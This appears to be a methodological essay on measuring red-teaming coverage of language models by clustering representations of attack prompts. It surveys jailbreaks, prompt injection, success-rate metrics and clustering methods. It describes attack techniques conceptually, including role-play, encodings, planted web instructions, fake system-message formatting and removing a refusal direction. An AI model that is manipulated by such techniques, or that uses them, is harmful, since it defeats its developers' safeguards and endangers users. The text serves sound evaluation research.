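# Measuring red-teaming coverage by clustering internal representations of attack prompts

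## What does it mean to cover a model's attack space?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. For a large language model, this involves looking for inputs that make the model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as explaining how to commit a crime or sending a user's private files to a stranger. People search for these inputs by hand and also automate the search, often using a second language model (the attacker model) to write the attack prompts. The model being tested is called the target model. After each attack, a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded.

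A red team that has run ten thousand attacks can report how many worked, but usually not how much of the space of possible attacks they sampled. A model may have withstood the test only because nobody tried an attack that would have worked. Red-teaming coverage is an attempt to measure how much of that space the team tried. One way to measure it is to turn each attack prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), group similar vectors, and count how many groups the test reached.

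### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and success rates

In refusal training, developers show a chat model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing them. They also include harmless requests that look alarming, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too. A refusal dataset is a collection of such prompts, both harmful and harmless, that developers use for training or testing.

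A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Typically the attacker keeps the harmful request and changes its presentation, for instance by putting it into a role-play or an encoding. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 264 prompts about hazardous subjects, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The effect varied considerably between models, and three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because the jailbreak format itself triggered refusals.

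Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that a model does not reliably separate instructions to follow from material to work on. A model that reads email or browses the web takes in text from people other than its user, so an attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or document that the model may then carry out. This is indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker types text into the chat to try to override the application developer's instructions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that introduces a taxonomy of injections named PIAtlas, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works. Making a translation tool write code is an injection, even if the code is harmless. Using role-play to get forbidden content from a model with no developer instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no such instructions to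 override. Many attacks are both jailbreaks and injections.

The usual score for either kind is the attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of individual attacks that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The two rates can differ greatly. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections against web-browsing agents, reports success by task for an adaptive attacker that revises its text after each failure. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, that attacker succeeded on 78.91% of 1,024 tasks within eight attempts and on 93.55% within 64. The target and tasks were the same, so a scenario-level rate means little without the number of attempts.

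### Why the success rate is not enough

A low attack success rate (ASR) could mean that the model resists attacks in general, or only that it happens to resist the ones tested. The ASR alone can't distinguish these cases, since it is an average over the attacks the testers included. The difference matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, a paper on an automated red-teaming method, put this as an inequality. Sort all attacks into classes and call the full collection $\mathcal{C}$. For each class $c$, let $R_c(f)$ be the survival rate of the target $f$, meaning the share of scenarios in which it holds out against an attacker who does the best possible with attacks from that class alone. An evaluation that tries only some of the classes, a subset $S$, finds the lowest survival rate within $S$, and

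$$\min_{c \in S} R_c(f) \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c(f).$$

This is because adding classes to a list can only lower its minimum or leave it unchanged. The two sides are equal only if the testers included a weakest class. Any error from omitted classes therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

Their worked example is Gemini 3.8 Flash. On one set of tool-use scenarios, the model survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases at 150 attempts per scenario. Survival fell to 36% when the attacker had to use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing in which planted text imitates the formatting of a more trusted source. Damianakis and Psounis take both figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Survival of this kind is a strict standard. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which also tests Gemini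 3.8 Flash, counts a scenario as resisting *k* attempts only if all of the first *k* fail.

Out of every 100 scenarios, the general attacker broke 40 and the restricted one broke 64. Even if the 64 include all 40, turn injection broke at least 24 scenarios that the general attacker did not.

The example fits the inequality a little awkwardly. A general attacker is presumably free to use turn injection too, so an ideal one would do at least as well as an attacker confined to a single technique. The 60% therefore reflects a search that didn't make full use of an option it had, which is also how Damianakis and Psounis read it. I think the more useful lesson for anyone assessing a red-team result is that letting an attacker use any technique is poor evidence that it tried them all.

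The survival rate could also be lower than 36%, because some other technique may work better and different techniques may break different scenarios. For example, if one class of techniques breaks half the scenarios and a second class breaks the other half, the survival rate for each class is 50%, and so is the minimum, but an attacker who uses both classes breaks every scenario.

ASR can also mislead when testers use it to compare two red-teaming methods. Damianakis and Psounis quote results from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system for agents. A search that only exploited known successes had a higher ASR than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). A vulnerability here is a combination of consequence, method and environment. Of the three defences ASPIRE tested, PI-Guard lowered ASR the most, but MELON removed more of the distinct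 vulnerabilities (18.8% against PI-Guard's 12.5%). None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

### From lines of code to clusters of prompts

Software testers face the same problem, since a program can pass all its tests and still be full of faults if the tests never run most of its code. They have long addressed it in part with tools that measure code coverage, the share of lines that run during testing. If coverage is 80%, a fifth of the lines never ran, and the tool can list them. High coverage doesn't rule out faults, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. For example, a line that divides one number by another works until the divisor is zero. Low coverage is more informative, since no test can expose a fault in a line it never runs. Researchers later applied the idea to neural networks by counting the artificial neurons that a test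 set activates.

The analogy is hard to extend to the denominator, because a prompt space has no ready-made list of parts like the lines of a program. Counting every possible prompt is possible in principle but gives a number too large to be useful. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ texts of just 50 tokens. The share any red team could test is zero to more than two hundred decimal places, and nearly all of those texts are gibberish. A usable denominator needs larger units, where testing one member gives some information about the rest. Experts can construct these units by writing a taxonomy such as PIAtlas, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques in the version in the *AUTOPI* paper. The alternative is to compute the units from the prompts themselves.

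A language model converts each token in a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and may contain several thousand numbers. To represent a whole prompt, researchers often use the hidden state of the last token, which can include information from all the earlier tokens. They can also use a separate text encoder instead of the target model. A text encoder is a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and its output for a whole text is called a sentence embedding.

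The numbers serve as coordinates that give each prompt a position, as on a map, but with thousands of directions instead of two. Similar prompts sit close together, so the prompts form groups with mostly empty space between them. A clustering algorithm draws a boundary around each group, or cluster. To measure a test set's coverage, a researcher first finds the clusters in a large collection of prompts, the reference set, then places the test prompts on the same map and counts the clusters that contain at least one of them. If the reference set yields 200 clusters and the test prompts land in 50, representational coverage is 25%.

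Measuring coverage this way has two weaknesses. A kind of attack with no prompts in the reference set forms no cluster, so missing it doesn't lower the measured coverage. And a single test prompt is enough to mark a cluster as covered, however large the cluster is. The second weakness matters less if neighbouring prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture something similar for prompt injections, that successful ones form dense regions, one for each way of building an attack, separated by gaps that small edits rarely cross. They expect this only under a representation that captures how an attack is built, which an ordinary sentence encoder may not do.

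### Four things a coverage claim can be about

Writers use "coverage" for at least four different counts. Representational coverage concerns the inputs tried. A second count concerns attack techniques, the ways of building an attack, and a third concerns harm categories, the bad outcomes attacks aim at. The fourth is the number of kinds of failure found, where failures that share a cause count once.

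Maple and colleagues keep techniques and harm categories strictly apart, arguing that any technique can serve any harmful purpose. Their benchmark crosses eleven hazards with twelve jailbreaks, though they left one jailbreak out of the results because of a problem with the evaluator. They claim to cover the categories in their taxonomy but explicitly do not claim to cover every variant of an attack. Technique coverage can itself be measured in two ways. A benchmark designer may count the techniques that a test set contains, while Damianakis and Psounis measure the share of techniques with at least one successful attack. Under their definition, a low figure can mean either that the test was narrow or that the target resisted the attacks.

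An invented case shows how far the counts can diverge. Two teams test a bank's chat assistant. Team A writes 1,000 prompts on every subject it can think of, all of them role-plays. Team B writes 50 prompts, all requests for help with fraud, with ten for each of five techniques: role-play, encoding, switching language, claiming authority and faking a system message. The clusters come from a sentence encoder that groups prompts mostly by topic.

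| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Clusters reached | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Techniques tried | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Techniques with a success | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Harm categories tried | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Failure kinds found | 1 | 3 |

All 400 of Team A's successes exploit the same weakness, which is that the assistant stops following its rules when it plays a character. Team B's four successful techniques expose that weakness and two others: the assistant's refusals barely work outside plain English, which both the encoded and the translated prompts exploit, and it treats any text formatted like a system message as genuine. Team A's test looks much better by ASR and clusters reached, but a developer deciding what to repair would learn more from Team B's. Team B would still miss any failure that appears only in the three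 harm categories it didn't test.

The last row of the table has no denominator because nobody has a list of all the ways a model can fail, whereas a team can list its clusters, techniques and harm categories before it starts. A team can also raise the other counts by writing more varied prompts, even if those prompts reveal no new failures. A cluster score is therefore worth reporting as a measure of safety testing only if test sets that reach more clusters also tend to find more kinds of failure, which has to be tested empirically.

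## Which representation of a prompt should be clustered?

The number of clusters a test set reaches depends on what the vectors encode. In the bank chat assistant example, Team A reached 18 of 20 clusters because the encoder grouped prompts mostly by topic. An encoder that grouped prompts by technique would have put Team A's 1,000 role-plays into one or two clusters. The four main options are a sentence embedding of the prompt, the target model's hidden states, features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from those hidden states, and a representation of the model's response.

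### Sentence embeddings group prompts by topic

Sentence embeddings are the easiest representation to obtain. They require only the prompt's text and a separate encoder, so a red team can use them without access to the target's internals. A prompt has the same embedding whichever model is under attack, which makes it easy to compare test sets across targets. However, this also means that the clusters don't reflect how a given target processes the prompt. For example, a target may refuse one prompt and fully answer another with an almost identical embedding.

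Much of the meaning of a harmful request is its subject, so an encoder tends to place requests on the same subject close together. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), which concerns prompts for cyberattacks, embeds harmful requests with a small encoder and groups them with k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters, $k$, by assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre. With $k$ set to 14, the number of attack categories in the paper's taxonomy, the clusters broadly supported those categories. Such clusters are useful for checking which harms a test set covers. The requests had no jailbreak around them, so the result doesn't show whether the same encoder could distinguish jailbreak techniques.

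An attack prompt's embedding depends on both the request and how it is presented. A role-play about fraud may end up closer to a plain question about fraud than to a role-play about weapons. This confound between topic and technique is the main obstacle to using clusters to measure how many kinds of attack a team has tried.

One remedy is to delete the request before embedding the prompt. Damianakis and Psounis replaced the request with a placeholder in each of 4,663 injection templates from 13 benchmarks. They also instructed one encoder, F2LLM-v2-14B, to "represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." They compared this "steered" encoder with the same encoder without the instruction and with a second encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

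They then ran k-means with 33 clusters, the number of techniques in the templates' PIAtlas labels, and measured agreement with those labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI). Random groupings score 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1. Most templates combine several techniques, so they compared the clusters with 631 distinct label combinations, which 33 clusters could not have matched perfectly.

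| | Steered F2LLM | Plain F2LLM | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI, all templates | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| AMI without the ASB benchmark | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Pairs in the same cluster: same benchmark, same techniques | 47.8% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Pairs in the same cluster: same benchmark, different techniques | 9.3% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| Pairs in the same cluster: different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

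Grouping the templates by their source benchmark, without looking at the text, gives an AMI of 0.40, which is higher than either unsteered encoder scored. The instruction helped, but much of the improvement comes from ASB, which supplies 2,000 of the templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Without ASB, the steered encoder's lead over the plain one shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04, and grouping by benchmark scores 0.32.

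The last row of the table is the most worrying for coverage. Templates that used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks almost never shared a cluster, so each benchmark's writing style still strongly affected the embedding. A red team could therefore raise its cluster count by borrowing another benchmark's wording without trying any new techniques. Damianakis and Psounis leave finding a representation that fully reflects how an attack is built as an open problem.

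Another option is to cluster the difference between the embeddings of the bare request and the full attack prompt. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) finds that this difference separates attack strategies into groups. The tester must know the bare request to compute the difference, and often doesn't for prompts collected from the internet.

### Hidden states depend on the layer and the token

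Using hidden states requires access to the target's internals, so outside testers can use them only with open-weight models. Clustering them groups prompts that the target processes similarly at the chosen layer, and those similarities may include whatever leads the model to refuse. Hidden states also reflect topic, language, length and formatting. They are specific to one model, so a clustering made for one target doesn't automatically apply to another, or to a later version of the same target.

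An early experiment shows why hidden states are appealing and why they are difficult to interpret. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ran 200 queries from each of four sets through Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The sets were ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmful requests with an adversarial suffix. An optimisation program called GCG finds the suffix by searching for a string of tokens that makes the model comply.

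Zhou and colleagues extracted the hidden states after blocks 4, 9, 16 and 31 (a block is one layer of the model, and 31 is the last) and ran k-means on each set. The ordinary questions and their paraphrases shared a cluster at all four blocks. The refused requests and the attacks shared a cluster at block 4, but gradually moved apart and were clearly separate at block 31. Zhou and colleagues conclude that hidden states can be used to distinguish normal, refusing and abnormal behaviour, and could therefore be a basis for coverage criteria.

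However, all the attacks used optimised suffixes, which usually look like gibberish, so the final clusters may separate odd text from normal text rather than successful attacks from refused requests. The late separation is some evidence against this, since early layers tend to stay closer to the surface of the text, but later layers could also encode how odd a text is. A better test would include jailbreaks in ordinary prose and harmless questions with similar gibberish attached.

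The choice of layer can also change the result. In the experiment, a tester who looked only at block 4 would have counted refused requests and attacks as one cluster. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose the layers that worked best in tests for changing refusal behaviour: layer 20 for Gemma-2-9B-IT, layer 14 for Qwen-7B-Chat, and, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 16 to increase refusals and layer 12 to suppress them. The best layer for controlling refusals may not be the best for clustering attacks, so a coverage study would need its own check. A tester must also choose what to extract at each layer. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) examines both the hidden states and the outputs of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

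The next setting is which token or tokens to use. Chat software adds formatting tokens after the user's text to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Joad and colleagues analyze features at the token just before the response, which they treat as the model's decision state. Clusters at that token are likely to reflect what the model is about to do. Averaging over all tokens instead gives more weight to whatever takes up most of the prompt, so a long role-play can outweigh a one-line request. That may help a tester group prompts by technique but make it harder to group them by harm.

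Centring means subtracting the average vector of the reference set from every prompt's vector. Its effect depends on how the clustering algorithm measures similarity. Many researchers use the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from 1 if they point the same way to −1 if they point in opposite directions. If all prompts share a large common component, centring removes it, so the cosine reflects the differences between them. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Centring has no effect on standard k-means, which uses straight-line distances, because subtracting the same vector from every point leaves those distances unchanged. A test set should also be centred on the reference set's average, because using its own average would shift it relative to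 the clusters.

Finally, researchers often compress the vectors before clustering them. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. In a varied collection of prompts, those directions may mostly reflect topic or source, so compression can discard the smaller differences between techniques. Damianakis and Psounis warn of this risk but note that compression can also remove unhelpful variation in wording. For a two-dimensional map of their templates, they tried four compression methods and kept the one that agreed best with their labels, so the map's neatness is not independent evidence for the taxonomy.

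### Sparse autoencoders let the tester choose what counts as similar

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because models store many concepts as overlapping patterns across the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that separates these patterns. It converts a hidden state $x$ into a much longer vector $a$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

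Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$, while keeping nearly all the entries of $a$ at zero. The function $\sigma$ helps by setting negative or small values to zero. The entries of $a$ are the SAE's features. Because so few are active at once, each tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a mention of dogs.

The same method works on sentence embeddings. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits 1,024-dimensional embeddings into 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time, and loses less than 8% of the variation in the embeddings.

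Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE to analyse collections of text. They pass each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest value that each of the SAE's 65,536 features reaches on any token. A language model labelled each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't. To cluster texts, they mark each feature as present or absent and measure the similarity of two texts as the number of features present in both divided by the number present in either. A researcher interested in one property can first discard every feature whose label is unrelated to it.

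One experiment compared ways of clustering 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. So did an encoder that accepts instructions, even when asked to group by reasoning style. Keeping only the SAE features related to reasoning produced groups based on how the solutions were written, such as those using words like "First" and "Then". These groups were somewhat fuzzy. For the three clusters the paper displays, a language model given only the cluster descriptions assigned between 55% and 75% of the solutions to their original cluster.

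In principle, a red team could do the same with features for role-play, claimed authority or fake formatting, and ignore the subject of the request. Jiang and colleagues tested their clustering on maths solutions, news paragraphs and film descriptions, so it remains a hypothesis that this would work for attack prompts. The red team would need access to the internals of the reader model but not those of the target. If the reader is a different model from the target, the features describe the text and are only weak evidence of how the target processes it.

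The method can't group prompts by a concept that the SAE didn't learn or that has no label. Jiang and colleagues had labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and they suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire, which supplied the SAE, removed many harmful features. This makes the limitation a particular problem for red teaming. SAEs also take more compute to run than ordinary encoders, and they aren't trained to measure similarity between texts.

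### Representing the response

A tester can also cluster attacks by how the target responds. A sentence encoder, or an SAE with a separate reader model, needs only the response text, while using hidden states from generation again requires access to the target's internals. In either case, the tester has to run every attack before clustering it.

Clustering attacks by the target model's responses groups those that lead to similar behaviour, so the clusters correspond more closely to kinds of failure. But attacks that the model refuses in similar words may all fall into one cluster, even if they use ten different techniques. The number of clusters then depends on the model's weaknesses as well as on the breadth of the test. Differences in topic may also make two answers about different crimes look unalike, even if the same weakness produced both.

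*TERM* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, averages a representation of each prompt from the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over up to the first eight steps of generation. Some families of jailbreak formed fairly distinct groups, but others overlapped with each other or with harmless prompts, and no single region contained all the families. The separation was less clear than in the results from Zhou and colleagues, as one might expect with more than one kind of attack. The plots also changed with the choice of harmless prompts, and *TERM* presents them only as qualitative illustrations.

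### Refusal is not a single direction

Hidden states contain much that has nothing to do with safety. One way to filter it out is to project them onto safety-related directions, as RACC and some other coverage methods do. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that adding or removing one direction in a model's hidden states could often switch refusals on or off. If that direction captured everything relevant to safety, a tester could reduce each hidden state $x$ to the single number $x \cdot r$, where $r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction.

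Joad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of refusal share one direction. They built 11 sets of prompts, or splits, from four datasets. Six involve safety, content policy or professional advice, and a seventh consists of harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. The other four contain requests the model should decline for other reasons, such as being incomplete or asking for something the model can't do. For each split, they subtracted the average hidden state of 32 harmless prompts from that of 32 prompts calling for refusal.

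On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between these directions varied widely, and only about a third of the 55 pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The highest was 0.917, between hate speech and help with crime, and the lowest was −0.062, between wrongly refused prompts and incomplete requests. The direction for general safety refusals had a cosine of only 0.127 with the one for incomplete requests.

Part of a cosine of 0.5 can result from the method, so the two directions may agree less than the number may suggest. Ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If two kinds of refusal were as far from each other as each was from the harmless prompts, the three averages would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions would meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5.

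Clustering the directions gave two groups, one containing the seven safety and policy splits and the other the four kinds of incomplete or impossible request. The division isn't sharp. The safety split from the CoCoNot dataset had a cosine of 0.719 with a CoCoNot split from the other group, for questions with no determinate answer, and 0.663 with the general safety direction, which comes from a different dataset. Dataset wording may therefore have some effect, as it did with the injection templates.

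Topic seems to explain less. The prompts covered 18 subjects, and every split included many of them. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities and steered the model with the resulting direction, refusals citing the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had small effects or none, so there is only partial evidence that topic and refusal type are separable.

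These results are compatible with the earlier finding that one direction can control refusals. Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. Removing the safety direction, however, cut refusals to 0% to 15% in the seven safety and policy splits but left them at 34% to 45% in the other four. A direction can therefore control refusals well and still be a poor summary of why the model refuses.

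A single harm axis can hide gaps in coverage because it gives the same score to any two prompts that differ only in directions perpendicular to it. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports a jailbreak detector that gave nearly identical score distributions to six families of attack, including role-play and prefix injection. This is desirable in a detector, but a coverage measure based on those scores would not show whether a team had tried one family or all six.

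The axis may not separate harmful prompts from helpful ones cleanly. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) found that the two kinds of prompt activate overlapping regions in models from the Llama and Qwen families. Detectors could still be accurate, because two groups can overlap a great deal and still differ enough for a classifier to separate most of their members.

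A single axis is a better approximation for a team that cares only about safety and policy refusals, where the cosines range from 0.39 to 0.917. Several directions would preserve more of the differences between refusals. But all these directions describe reasons for refusing, and an attacker can use the same technique on requests that the model would refuse for different reasons. A team that wants to count techniques would still need a representation of how the attack is built.

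### Do different representations give the same clusters?

Few studies directly test whether different representations produce the same clusters, but indirect evidence suggests that they often don't. Damianakis and Psounis compared each encoder's clusters with their labels, not with the other encoders' clusters, but two clusterings that score 0.51 and 0.25 against the same labels must differ. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the grouping changed between layers of a single model.

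Jiang and colleagues come closest to a direct check. They clustered maths solutions using SAE features, then measured how tightly each cluster held together in the space of ordinary embeddings, compared with a random sample of solutions. The three displayed clusters were only about 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter than random, while clusters made from the ordinary embeddings were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter. This difference is unsurprising, because the SAE clusters were supposed to capture something that ordinary embeddings miss. But it means that a test set could reach every cluster in one space and still leave large parts of the other untested.

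A coverage percentage means little unless the tester also reports the encoder or model, the layer, the token and any compression used. Repeating the count with a second representation would also help when comparing two test sets. If the ranking reverses, the percentages can't support a general claim that one set covers more of the attack space.

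## How do clusters become a coverage number?

Once a tester has chosen a representation, computing coverage takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference set of prompts and convert each prompt into a vector.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on the vectors and keep the resulting clusters fixed.
3. Convert the test prompts into vectors with the same settings, and assign each one to a cluster or to none.
4. Count the clusters that contain at least one test prompt, and divide by the total number of clusters.

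The tester should keep the test prompts out of the reference set. Otherwise a batch of near-identical test prompts could form its own cluster, which would then count toward the test set's coverage.

### Choosing the reference set

The reference set supplies the denominator, so coverage is a share of what that set contains. If the set is a public jailbreak collection, coverage measures how much of the publicly known attack space the test reaches. If the set is logged user prompts, coverage measures how well the test matches actual use, where attacks may be rare.

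Public collections let other testers reproduce the result, but they can be narrow. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating the probability of rare failures, counts about 200 distinct behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. Adding variants brought the collection to about 2,000, still too limited to represent the diversity of a real deployment. Variants are also a poor substitute for new behaviours when measuring coverage, because most rewordings of a request fall in the same cluster as the original.

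One large source can dominate the clustering. In one test run by Damianakis and Psounis, for example, 98 successful injections shared a template and differed only in the attacker's goal. An algorithm may split such a group into several clusters based on small differences. Removing near-duplicates and capping the number of prompts from each source both reduce this problem.

### k-means puts every prompt in a cluster

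After the tester chooses $k$, the number of clusters, k-means places $k$ centres among the vectors, often at random, and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres,

$$\sum_{x \in R} \min_{j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

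where $R$ is the reference set and $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. Different starting positions can lead to different clusters, so testers usually run the algorithm several times.

A common way to choose $k$ is the silhouette score. An item's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 where clusters overlap. The average over all items often doesn't clearly favour one $k$. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) clusters 82 language models by their behaviour and reports average scores of 0.250 for three clusters and 0.242 for both four and five. It doesn't use k-means, but the score works the same way. If prompts gave similar scores, three and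 five would be almost equally defensible as the denominator of the coverage number.

K-means also divides data that has no natural groups. *Clustering without clusters* (2026) warns that researchers who rely on it can mistake continuous variation in brain recordings for a set of discrete states. Arbitrary cells can still serve as a grid for checking which regions a test set covers, but a tester shouldn't describe them as kinds of attack.

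Forced assignment also causes a problem at step 3. A test prompt unlike anything in the reference set still has a nearest centre, so k-means counts it as covering a familiar cluster. A tester can avoid this by setting a maximum distance and listing any prompt beyond it separately. One possible maximum is the 99th percentile of the reference prompts' distances from their own centres.

### HDBSCAN leaves outliers unassigned

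HDBSCAN looks for regions where vectors are densely packed. Its predecessor, DBSCAN, requires the tester to fix a radius. It assigns a point to a dense region if the point has enough neighbours within that radius, adds the points on the region's edge, and labels the rest "noise". No single radius suits both tight and loose groups, so HDBSCAN considers many levels of density, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) explains.

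*Semi-Supervised Classification and Clustering Analysis for Variable Stars* (2022) describes how HDBSCAN forms clusters. HDBSCAN first increases the distances between points in sparse areas and leaves distances in dense areas unchanged. It then connects all the points with the shortest possible set of links. Next, it cuts the links from longest to shortest, which splits the data into smaller and smaller groups, and it treats points that split off in groups below a minimum size as noise. It keeps as clusters the groups that survive over the widest range of densities.

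HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters, but the tester chooses settings that influence it. The minimum cluster size rules out small groups. The minimum number of samples controls how many close neighbours a point needs, so raising it causes more points to be labelled as noise. A third setting, epsilon, stops the algorithm from splitting groups below a given distance. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) introduced epsilon because HDBSCAN can break a dense region into many micro-clusters.

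HDBSCAN can also return one cluster or none. That may describe the data accurately, but the number of clusters is then not useful for measuring coverage.

The prompts that HDBSCAN labels as noise may include rare attack techniques with too few examples to form a cluster. A coverage score that counts only clusters leaves these techniques out of the denominator. *A Hybrid Approach* shows how ignoring noise can mislead. Its score for agreement with the true groups ignored noise points, so two clusterings received perfect scores even though one had discarded an entire group as noise. Testers who use HDBSCAN should therefore report the share of reference prompts it left out.

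### A cluster analysis of real attacks

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used HDBSCAN to describe what its automated attacker found. On each attempt, the system selects a harmful request and a jailbreak tactic from a public collection of about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics, and an attacker model combines them into a prompt. A small neural network learns from the results which combinations are likely to work. The "subtle" version explores more, and the "aggressive" version concentrates on what has already succeeded. Each version made 10,000 attempts against Meta's Llama-3-70B.

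They clustered the embeddings of the successful requests and tactics, with the minimum cluster size and minimum samples both set to 15 and epsilon set to 0.25. Their system assembles each attack from a known request and a known tactic, so they could cluster the two separately and avoid confounding topic with technique. However, the tactic clusters reflect the instructions given to the attacker model, which it may not always have followed.

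| Llama-3-70B | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Distinct requests among them | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Request clusters | 14 | 24 |

The subtle version's successes also fell into nine families of tactics. The four largest (fictional framing, role-play, obfuscation and false justification) made up 89% of the successes.

The aggressive version's 24 clusters don't show that it covered more. Zymet and colleagues attribute the higher count to the larger number of successes and describe the extra clusters as finer divisions, with a similar spread across harm categories and more concentration on medical and health topics. The fixed minimum cluster size of 15 helps explain why more successes produce more clusters. A theme that accounts for 0.5% of successes has about eight examples among 1,552, too few for a cluster, but about 22 among 4,500. The aggressive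 version also succeeded with fewer distinct requests, so it must have reused many of them. If the analysis kept the repeats, one request used 15 times could have formed a cluster by itself.

Neither count is a coverage percentage, because Zymet and colleagues clustered each version's successes separately. Both versions drew from the same collection of requests, so clustering that collection once and assigning both sets of successes to those clusters would have allowed each version's coverage to be calculated as a share of the same total.

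### Scoring by clusters, by mass and by distance

Suppose the reference set has $N$ prompts in $K$ clusters, $C_1$ to $C_K$. Let $h_j$ be 1 if at least one prompt in the test set $T$ falls in cluster $C_j$, and 0 otherwise. Cluster coverage is the share of clusters reached:

$$\text{Cov}(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j.$$

Coverage weighted by reference mass is the share of reference prompts that lie in those clusters:

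$$\text{Cov}_{\text{mass}}(T) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{|C_j|}{N}\, h_j.$$

In an invented example, a reference set has 1,000 prompts in 20 clusters, and a test set of 200 prompts reaches 14 of those clusters. The six missed clusters contain 90 reference prompts. Coverage is therefore 14/20 = 0.70 by cluster count and 910/1,000 = 0.91 by mass.

The two figures differ because the missed clusters are small, averaging 15 prompts against 65 for the others. Weighting by mass makes sense if the reference set reflects how often each kind of prompt occurs in use. In a collection of known attacks, a cluster may be small only because few people have published that kind of attack, and an attacker can still choose it. Counting clusters equally is the safer default for such a collection, although it gives a cluster of trivial oddities as much weight as a major technique. Reporting both figures is easy and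 shows whether the gaps are in large or small clusters.

A third measure doesn't need clusters. The covering radius is the greatest distance from any reference prompt to its nearest test prompt:

$$r(T) = \max_{x \in R}\; \min_{t \in T}\; d(x,t).$$

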